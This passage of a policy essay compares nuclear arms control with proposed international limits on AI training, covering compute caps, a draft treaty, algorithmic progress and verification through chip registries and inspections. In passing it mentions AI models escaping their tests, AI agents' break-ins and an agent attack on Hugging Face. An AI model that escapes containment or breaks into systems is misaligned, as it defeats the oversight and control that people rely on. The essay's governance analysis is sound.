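The essay attributes the 81 years without nuclear war in large part to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials planned an invasion of the island without knowing how many nuclear weapons the Soviets already had there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to escort it home were carrying nuclear missiles.

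The essay probably understates the treaty's role. South Korea ratified it in 1975, during the American campaign to stop its weapons programme. The treaty gave the United States a commitment it could hold South Korea to and inspectors who could check compliance, so crediting either pressure or the treaty alone is misleading. But Argentina and Brazil had abandoned their programmes years before they joined, which supports the essay's account.

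If the essay is right that nuclear disarmament has no history of decades of steady success through treaties, limits on AI have less to match. That weakens the claim that AI restriction can't match nuclear disarmament. But the essay also argues that governments can track nuclear materials much better than the components of AI, and that private companies are developing AI faster than states can regulate it. It concludes that AI needs a system of its own. Christopher David LaRoche, a nuclear policy researcher, and Ankit Panda, host of a War on the Rocks podcast, reach a related conclusion in the episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026). They argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework, and that the same is true of nuclear weapons.

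The essay also notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn a theoretical danger into political pressure. Reports of models escaping from their tests alarmed Washington, but the escapes have not yet caused widespread harm and mean little to most people. Even after Hiroshima, progress was slow. The Baruch Plan failed within a year and a half, and the first treaty restricting nuclear tests came only in 1963.

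## What an AI equivalent of disarmament would remove

Each nuclear agreement specified what states had to give up or forgo, such as a class of missiles or nuclear tests. An AI agreement would have to be equally specific. The main candidates are published weights, private weights, chips, data centres, large training runs and particular military uses.

### What governments could give up

Disarmament works best with things that inspectors can count, that civilians can do without, and that stay gone for a long time once they are removed.

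The last condition is a matter of degree, measured by reconstitution time, the time a party needs to regain a capability it has given up. If regaining it takes ten years, other countries have time to notice and respond, but a party that can regain it in an afternoon has given up very little.

Nuclear warheads have no civilian use, but they meet the other two conditions less well. American and Russian inspectors counted deployed warheads but not those in storage, and the United States still has thousands of plutonium cores from warheads it took apart. Fissile material is easier to track in some ways. Afina and Lewis point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that inspectors can discover secret work from the tiniest traces it leaves. But the plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material.

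Published weights fail all three conditions. Nobody knows how many copies exist, and the same file can help a hospital or a hacker. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, concedes that stopping people from using models that are already public is not feasible. Private weights come only slightly closer to meeting the conditions. A developer can delete its copies in front of witnesses, but it can't prove that no employee kept another on a portable drive.

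Chips are much easier to count, at least in bulk. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, but one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. But a government that destroyed its AI chips would also shut down every civilian service that runs on them, and the loss would last only if factories stopped making new chips. Closing a data centre achieves less, since the owner can move the chips to another building.

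A government can give up large training runs by not doing them. Companies and hospitals could keep using the models they have, but would lose the better ones that might have followed. Unlike with chips, a government could give up AI that chooses military targets without depriving civilians of anything. But an inspector looking at a drone can't tell whether a person or a program picks its targets, and a software update could restore the program overnight.

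| What states would give up | Can inspectors count it? | Can civilians do without it? | Does its removal last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | Yes, if the owner allows it | Yes | Only if the fissile material goes too |
| Fissile material | Mostly, but a bomb's worth is easy to hide | Bomb-grade uranium, yes; enrichment plants, no | Years, if the plants go too |
| Published weights | No | No | No |
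| Private weights | No | No | Only until someone finds a copy or repeats the training |
| AI chips | In large numbers | No | Years, if chip factories close too |
| Data centres | The large ones | No | Only until the owner installs the chips elsewhere |
| Large training runs | Yes, if inspectors can watch the chips | Largely, since existing models keep working | Less each year, as methods improve |
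| Particular military uses | No | Yes | No |

Large training runs are the most promising AI candidate. None of the rows in the table, including the two nuclear ones, passes every test.

### Rearming after disarmament

The game theorist Thomas Schelling discussed this weakness of nuclear disarmament in a 1962 essay, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament". He returned to it in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), after several former American officials had revived the goal of abolition. He complained that hardly anyone was asking whether a world without nuclear weapons would be safer than one with a few.

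Schelling's thought experiment starts after every nuclear state has dismantled its weapons. The states still have their scientists and laboratories, and some have probably hidden fissile material. Schelling remarked that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. When a major war threatens, each government assumes that the others will start rebuilding their weapons, so it starts too. Whoever finishes first can bomb the others' facilities, or threaten to do so unless they let its inspectors in. Every former nuclear power would therefore keep plans ready for rebuilding its own weapons and destroying its rivals' facilities, and could carry them out in any crisis.

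For Schelling, a state "has" the bomb in the sense that Switzerland has an army, which could exist tomorrow if the government decided today. The useful question is how many weapons a state could produce and by when. He thought India might need a few weeks or less to produce weapons.

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling overrated what a handful of bombs can do. He argued that destroying cities has not won wars, and that governments would have to accept this before they agreed to disarm. They would also have set up a way to punish any country that cheated quickly with conventional forces. He thought only the United States and Russia could hide enough material, and that relations between them would have to be much better before either would disarm.

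Bollfrass is right that governments would choose whether to rearm and would weigh the drawbacks. But his argument relies on the good relations that made disarmament possible, and Schelling was asking what would happen after they broke down. A government facing defeat might rearm regardless of whether historians think bombing cities wins wars.

How quickly a state could rebuild depends mostly on what it keeps. The table uses the earlier examples of 400 modern centrifuges and a training run on 145,000 chips. Enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel takes 71 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so centrifuges that would need 100 days to produce a bomb's worth from natural uranium would need about 29 days starting from reactor fuel.

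| What the state kept | What it would have to do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material, laboratories and trained staff | Build warheads | Weeks or less, on Schelling's guess about India |
| Reactor fuel and 400 centrifuges | Enrich one bomb's worth, then build the bomb | A month for the enrichment |
| Only the knowledge of how to make a bomb | Build the plants first | Years |
| A hidden copy of a model and a server | Load the file | Hours |
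| Training code, data and 145,000 chips | Repeat the training run | 100 days |
| Only the knowledge of how to train a model | Build chip factories and data centres | A decade or more, on Scher and colleagues' estimate |

The times needed to rebuild nuclear weapons and AI after disarmament are closer than the usual contrast between the two suggests. Both are long if the state gives up its industrial plant and short if it doesn't. Even South Africa, which shredded its blueprints, kept enough uranium for several bombs. Nuclear disarmament can be reversed too, so the reversibility of AI disarmament is a poor reason for calling the nuclear case a better model.

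A drive with an AI model on it is even easier to hide than plutonium in a freezer, because it gives off no radiation and can be copied.

A race to restore AI might still be less dangerous than the race Schelling imagined. States that had limited their AI would keep their nuclear weapons, so a state that cheated would not face defenceless rivals. A head start of a few weeks would also matter much less, unless AI could do decisive damage in that time or improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. But states would still be tempted to strike first, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect.

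### Whether AI arms control is a category error

Dodge and Hochberg accuse both the American and Chinese governments of making a category error about AI, treating it as a kind of thing it isn't. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, they argue, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the chips, factories, engineers and electricity behind it. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find no difference in the equipment.

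This argument appears in the largely machine-written section of their article, but it does not depend on the news items there. Afina and Lewis had made much the same case in 2023. They thought inspections like the IAEA's would not work for something that is essentially software. They preferred to borrow from drug regulation, in which a regulator oversees each product's release.

The charge is convincing for model weights and military uses, which inspectors can't count, but much weaker for computing power. Dodge and Hochberg deny that inspections or ceilings could work for the inputs to AI, yet they also want strict controls on who gets chips, cloud access, software and skilled staff. Officials can't enforce such controls without finding out who has the chips. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that a country can refuse to sell chips without its rival's consent, while a treaty needs the rival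 to cooperate. That is a serious political objection, but it doesn't depend on the nature of AI.

Arms control can limit the size and testing of weapons as well as their number. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons without requiring either country to give up any warheads.

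### Forbidding the next step

People who want to restrict AI mostly reply that they want to stop developers from building more dangerous AI, not to destroy the AI that exists. A test ban similarly stops states from testing new bombs but lets them keep their old ones.

A test ban is useful because some weapons are very hard to develop without tests. The physicists in the Livermore experiment saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing it. Large training runs are a similar bottleneck for AI. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Their proposal therefore limits the number of operations in the run, just as the 1974 treaty set a limit in kilotons.

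They also cite an international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for forbidding a technology in advance. The precedent is weak. The ban covers the use and transfer of such lasers but not their development, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Armies also gave up little by accepting it, since they had other ways to disable an enemy soldier, whereas governments that believe superintelligence would bring lasting dominance would be giving up a great deal.

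The 1963 test ban treaty still allowed underground tests because they were hard to detect, and the superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years. AI developers would likewise put their effort into whatever an agreement left legal. They could improve a finished model with further training, known as post-training, or let it work longer on each answer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports a disagreement over whether limits should cover only the initial training or also post-training and the running of models.

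### The calls for a ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button" to block training runs above a set size. Governments could block them by restricting who gets the chips, or by requiring hardware that won't run at that scale without authorisation.

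In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Supporters included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

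Andrea Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, repeated the call in a June 2026 article for Persuasion. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement. Its members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build superintelligence. By his count, more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of the danger and called for binding limits.

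Miotti argues that such a ban is enforceable because advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, needs a long industrial process with a few dominant suppliers. But he concedes that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make superintelligence so cheap to develop that nobody could monitor its development. He uses this possibility to argue for acting soon, but it is also a reason to doubt that a ban would hold for long.

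His article doesn't say which training runs would be illegal. Without a clear threshold, a ban on "superintelligence" is hard to apply, because a developer can always say that its next model won't be superintelligent. Afina and Lewis raised a more basic objection in 2023, that nobody had hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 made a loss of control easier to imagine, but they are far from showing that AI could kill everyone.

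### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty of November 2025 fills in the details. They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods could well cause human extinction, and they want to postpone it until researchers know how to control it, possibly for decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much computing power that would take, it sets limits well below the largest models of its time:

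- States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval in advance from American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.
- For models that already existed, states would ban further training above 10²³ operations.
- Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored site.
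- Governments would track new chips from the factory onwards and could limit how many the factories make.
- States would ban research that makes general AI models more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, could continue.

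The limit on training is strict enough that a company could not legally train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. The run in the worked example, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would be 500 times the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do.

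The draft takes away much less of what people already have. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the training limit in mid-2025, and people could keep using them. A server with eight H200 chips would be too small to count as a site that must be declared, so its owner could run a published trillion-weight model without telling anyone. Calling the draft disarmament would be misleading, because it is a ban on the next step.

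### How a limit on training erodes

As training methods improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. If a capability needs 10²⁶ operations when a treaty begins, and that requirement falls to a third each year, then after three years it is 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴. If it falls to a sixth each year, it is 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³, which is below the draft's limit.

The next table repeats the calculation for other rates. The third column gives the time the run would take on 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that an owner doesn't have to declare. These times are based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s could do 10²² operations in 7.3 days.

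| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 undeclared chips | Years until a legal run of 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 25 years | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 years | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 11 months | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 10 weeks | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²² | 18 days | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 8 hours | 1.1 |

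Researchers disagree about which row is right. Scher and colleagues take their threefold figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which looked at models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only the initial stage of training. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included post-training, and found a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less computing power. The reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

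A treaty limit would probably erode more slowly than the highest figures suggest. Those figures are based on developers catching up with existing models, sometimes by training on a stronger model's answers. Developers may also have tuned the later models to the tests used in the comparison. After a worldwide halt, nobody would be releasing stronger models to imitate, although the old ones would still exist.

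*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on a single rate. It finds that new methods save much more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier estimate put the total saving over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for runs of 10¹⁶ operations it may have been only 20-fold. This suggests that a limit that forces developers into smaller runs might also reduce what they gain from better methods. But the largest runs that the draft allows are 100 million times larger than 10¹⁶ operations, so the effect near the limit could be slight.

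Progress has also been very uneven. The same study attributes 72 per cent of the gains at 2023 scale, measured logarithmically, to one design change, the switch to the transformer, on which nearly all large language models are based. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A limit that had looked safe for years could therefore fail within a month.

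An international body could lower the limits as methods improve. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, states would meet at least once a year to review the limits. But even at the threefold annual rate, keeping the limit on undeclared chips equally strict would require cutting it from 16 chips to less than one within three years. Governments would then have to register single chips. Scher and colleagues fear that governments would eventually have to monitor home computers too. Their draft restricts research because they would rather stop the methods from improving.

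Uranium enrichment doesn't have this problem, because a kilogram of bomb-grade uranium takes the same amount of separative work however good the centrifuges are. If AI methods kept improving threefold a year, a state that had kept the 145,000 chips from the worked example could, after three years, repeat that 100-day training run in under four days. Its reconstitution time would shrink without it breaking any rule.

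### Objections to the draft

The research ban is the hardest part of the draft to defend, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it. They argue it is feasible because few people can do frontier research. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, though about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Their closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret in the United States from the moment anyone produced it. It is still unclear whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar rule for AI would be harder to apply, because much of the relevant knowledge is already spread across private companies. It could also miss a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

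Critics could also say that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse it, but they expect the present course to be worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. That answer will not persuade people who think superintelligence is unlikely, because they see only the harm the tracking system could do.

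Reconstitution time is another problem, because the draft leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using existing models. A government that openly broke the agreement could therefore start a large training run at once. Destroying the chips and closing the factories would delay it by years, but Scher and colleagues decided that the extra time was not clearly worth the loss. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips, but a government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. They acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

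The draft therefore relies on force as a last resort. Treaty members could sabotage or bomb the data centres of any country trying to build superintelligence, including one that had never joined, and the other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression. The precedents include the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking a data centre in Russia, or in China if it had left the agreement, could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to make less likely.

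Dodge and Hochberg object to any agreement that slows both the United States and China, because they think China is behind in the most important areas, would cheat, and would gain from the delay. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead, but they think this is worthwhile because they believe everyone would lose if either country built superintelligence. They also admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such a treaty, and they propose starting with measures to build confidence and transparency.

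The draft may also have come too late. It assumes that existing models can't contribute much to building superintelligence simply by running, and Scher and colleagues thought this was still true in August 2025. If a model could do a large part of AI research, they say, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones. In Anthropic's 2026 test of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers more often than not, but that is far from showing that a model can do research unaided. If later models can, a ban on large training runs will leave the most dangerous AI in use.

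## Whether rivals could check an AI limit and would accept one

A limit on AI would hold between the United States and China only if each could check whether the other was complying. Even for nuclear weapons, governments spent decades developing such checks, known as verification, and they never covered everything.

### How governments checked nuclear limits

The first limits on American and Soviet missiles, agreed in 1972, relied on satellites for verification. A silo takes months to dig and cannot move, so each country could count the other's from orbit. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections on the ground because it feared spying.

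Satellites can't see how many warheads a missile carries, so START I, signed in 1991, counted each type of missile as carrying a fixed number. The two countries exchanged data from test flights, which helped to show how many warheads a type could release. Under New START, the host country's crew instead opened the front of a missile so that inspectors could count the objects inside, which stayed under a soft cover that hid their design.

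From the INF Treaty of 1987 onwards, the main treaties also required each country to list its missiles and where it kept them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains why such lists help even if a country lies. If Russia declared only a total, another government would have to know about most of its bases to prove the figure false, but one visit could expose a lie if Russia declared a number for each base. The inspectors mostly counted, measured lengths and read serial numbers. At a few missile assembly plants, 30 foreign monitors lived by the fence and checked anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile, but they could not go inside.

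IAEA inspections resemble a bank audit. States without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material each facility holds, and inspectors check those figures against what is there. They weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They also put seals and cameras on stored material so they don't have to recount what nobody has touched. This work cost about $150 million in 2022.

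Inspectors can't measure everything, so they choose containers at random. If someone has taken material from one container in 100, *n* random checks have a probability of about 1 − 0.99ⁿ of finding at least one such container. It takes about 230 checks to reach 90 per cent, the lower end of the IAEA's standard for its most sensitive material, and another 230 to reach 99 per cent. The same arithmetic would apply to AI chips listed in a reliable register. If 1,450 of the 145,000 chips in the earlier worked example were missing, inspectors who looked for 230 chosen at random would have a 90 per cent chance of discovering that at least one was gone.

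Test bans rely on instruments far from the test site. A network of about 300 stations detects shock waves, sound and radioactive particles, and it picked up all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

### What nobody verified

No treaty between Washington and Moscow let inspectors count warheads in storage or watch them being dismantled. Inspectors also never confirmed that the objects they were shown under soft covers were real warheads. They could use radiation detectors only to check the host country's claim that an object was non-nuclear.

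The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) original inspection agreements were meant for sites that states declared, and Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all built secret ones. Iraq's secret programme used buildings next to those the inspectors were visiting, and other governments learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask for access to almost any location. The IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

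Baker finds that the best verification system of each type has had no known major failure. But very few states have tried to cheat those systems, so this record is weaker evidence than it seems. Inspectors can also lose access. New START's on-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes of June 2025.

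### When inspections reveal too much

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both could save money by doing so and each could prove its compliance by letting the other inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own country attack. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

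In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. Each attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. *S* is the total value that the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and *G* is what the first state gains from new weapons, compared with being caught and punished. If the small discount on future payoffs is left out, a deal without inspections can hold when

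[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most the cheat could lose, multiplied by the chance that others discover the cheating. If S is 10, λ is 0.1, G is 50 and k is 1, the temptation is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ. Spies and satellites then have to catch at least a third of the failed attempts for the left side to match the temptation.

If they can't, the first state has to admit inspectors. Suppose inspections raise τ to 0.9. The watching state then detects cheating 91 per cent of the time, and a reward of 4 ÷ 0.91, or about 4.4, is enough to deter the first state from cheating. That leaves up to 5.6 for the watching state. But if its inspectors learn secrets that would make an attack worth more than 5.6, the watching state will do better by breaking the deal, so the first state will refuse to let them in.

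The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft required inspections, which Britain refused, partly because it feared France would discover how low British stocks had fallen. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept the same inspections at its own sites. The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators agreed on narrower checks, including a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

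Coe and Vaynman judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials said, and officials may exaggerate a danger to avoid an inspection. The Soviet leadership decided in the mid-1980s that its generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. A change of leader can therefore make inspections acceptable even if the weapons stay the same. In the later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues more generally that political upheaval at home can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

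For AI, how severe the trade-off is depends on what the inspectors look at. Counting chips reveals little that a rival could use. But an inspector who learns how a company trained its best model can copy the method, whereas a Russian officer who saw a covered American missile learned almost nothing about how to build one.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add two features of the technology itself. The harder it is to tell the technology's military form from its civilian form, the more closely inspectors have to look. Inspectors will also see more unrelated secrets if armies and the economy use the technology widely. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies and looked at attempts to limit them.

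| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian forms look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships and aircraft: treaties with limited monitoring |
| **Military and civilian forms look alike** | Nuclear materials and plants: treaties with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, satellites: almost no treaties |

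Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Their main example is the failure to ban weapons that attack satellites. By the late 1970s, the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to wreck it. Soviet negotiators kept asking to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

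Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, only the missiles were in silos, which made them easier to tell apart from space rockets. Coe and Vaynman give better satellites more credit than this change for the 1972 agreements, but the two developments came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

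The study excludes components and supporting technologies such as microprocessors, so AI's place in this table has to be inferred. A general AI model seems to belong in the dead zone, since hospitals and armies can use the same file. Military and civilian nuclear materials are also hard to tell apart, but an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about anything except enrichment.

How easily inspectors could check an AI treaty depends on what it limits. A ban on military AI would require them to tell military uses from civilian ones, which they mostly can't do. A cap on large training runs would apply to military and civilian runs alike, so inspectors would only have to find out how large a run was. They would still be working in data centres that hold other people's secrets, unless companies did their largest training runs at separate sites. This would make a training cap closer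 to a limit on nuclear materials than to one on cyber weapons, though civilians would lose the benefits of the forbidden models.

### Baker's conditional optimism

Baker asks whether governments could check rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips. He assumes that each chip would contain a checking mechanism, such as a log of its activity that shows signs of tampering. Inspectors would confirm that the mechanism was present and intact. He then goes through the likely objections and looks for a nuclear treaty that overcame something similar:

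- Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are. But nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the superpowers told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons.
- Inspections would cost money and interrupt work. By his rough estimate, they would cost about as much as the IAEA's or less.
- There is no precedent for them. But the best nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and Washington and Moscow inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

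Baker concludes that AI verification could become about as difficult as nuclear verification was. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' data, and governments would first have to set up a modest system that they could later expand. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, a company that any such system would cover.

The argument is sound within its scope, but both conditions are hard to meet. He also concedes that governments have cared less about AI risks than about nuclear ones, so they may refuse a burden they accepted for nuclear weapons. He considers only large training runs, so his scheme might not cover post-training or models that use more computing time on each answer.

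### Chips, electricity and records of work

Proposals have become more specific since 2023. Scher and colleagues, for example, want governments to keep a registry that tracks chips from the factory onwards, which is plausible because so few companies make them. Those companies already keep production and sales records, but no international body collects them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software, optional for customers, that could show which country a chip was in.

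Outsiders can already use satellite images to find large data centres. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so it needs rows of cooling equipment, which are visible in the images. Epoch AI uses these images, permits and other documents to estimate how much power each site draws. In September 2026 it ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts.

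A site's power gives only a rough count of its chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 10 per cent error on a 200-megawatt site amounts to about 14,000 chips. Power also doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Checks on workloads are meant to answer that question. A 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, which Baker draws on, would have chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights during training. The developer would later give inspectors a full account of the run, and the inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether the results matched. Researchers have worked on parts of this method, but no government has used it to check a rival.

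### Inspectors inside the laboratories

In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety argue that governments need not wait for such tools. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, visit data centres, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing, but not change anything. The two governments would also audit chipmakers' records and study satellite images and electricity use to look for undeclared projects.

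Inspectors with this much access could enforce more detailed rules than a cap on training. They could check that AI agents were not designing new models unsupervised, or that further training improved a model's safety and not its general abilities. No rival states have such an arrangement, but the article presents it as feasible because companies already keep most of the necessary records.

Whole-lab inspection would expose a company's secrets, and Coe and Vaynman consider the need to protect secrets the main obstacle to inspections. Choussat and Khoja reply that a determined state can steal these secrets anyway. Some secrets do get out through published research and staff who change jobs, but theft is slower and less complete than reading a company's files with permission. American inspectors would also probably learn less than Chinese ones, because the leading Chinese companies already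 publish many of their models and methods.

Nuclear warhead inspections were acceptable largely because inspectors could count the warheads without seeing how they worked. An AI company's records, however, would reveal how its models work. This weakens the article's closing argument that if inspectors could count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, they can check records in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen.

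Rivals might find inspectors from a neutral body easier to accept, since these could report only whether a company was complying. The IAEA said in 1998 that it knew of no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970, though it was judging its own record. But the United States reportedly used the UN inspection mission in Iraq to spy.

Another objection is that algorithmic progress leaves no physical trace. A nuclear test shakes the ground, but a better training method may exist only as a page of notes. Resident inspectors might notice such work at the companies they visit, but not at a university or an undeclared company. Nuclear treaties did not try to detect ideas for better bombs either. They checked the materials, missiles and tests that a country needed to use those ideas. AI researchers also need large numbers of chips to test their ideas at scale, so a limit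 on chips would slow them down. But the objection is more serious for AI, because each better method also reduces the computing power that a forbidden model needs.

### Reasons to refuse

Private companies own most of the chips and the best models, whereas governments owned the bombs. But private companies have accepted inspections before. They run many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects, and chemical manufacturers allow inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention after winning protection for their trade secrets. During the original IAEA negotiations, countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection. An AI treaty would probably need a similar offer, so that companies that complied didn't lose out to uninspected competitors.

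Some AI companies now want a slower race. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an essay published the same month that recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that a change that might otherwise take a year would take perhaps a decade. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

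A country that is ahead fears losing its lead. In May 2026 Anthropic urged American policymakers to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. It estimated that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A government that believes this has little reason to let Chinese inspectors into its laboratories.

A country that is behind fears that a limit will make its position permanent. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan only three-fifths as much tonnage in its largest warships as Britain or the United States. Many Japanese officers resented this, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. China might object for the same reason to any AI limit that preserved its present share of computing power. A ceiling above the current models of both China and the United States would be easier for China to accept, but it would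 also let China catch up, which many Americans want to prevent.

AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to frighten governments into accepting inspections, but even after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union took 42 years to sign a treaty under which they inspected each other's missiles. Governments responded faster to a narrower shock, agreeing on the text of the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections within six years of discovering how close Iraq had come to a bomb. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may be more like the Iraqi case, because it showed governments and companies a specific failure they could try to prevent.

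### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg think China supports AI arms control "because Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare the cheating they expect with China's record on trade agreements, Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct during the Cold War. The two legal systems do differ, and an independent court or a whistleblower is more likely to expose an American violation than a Chinese one.

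But Dodge and Hochberg's historical cases support a different conclusion. The other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, as Dodge and Hochberg point out, but did too little about it. Coe and Vaynman report that Allied inspections in Germany worked until the Allies withdrew them. American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defences, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. Baker finds only one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties with extensive inspections, concerning the Russian cruise missile that ended the INF Treaty.

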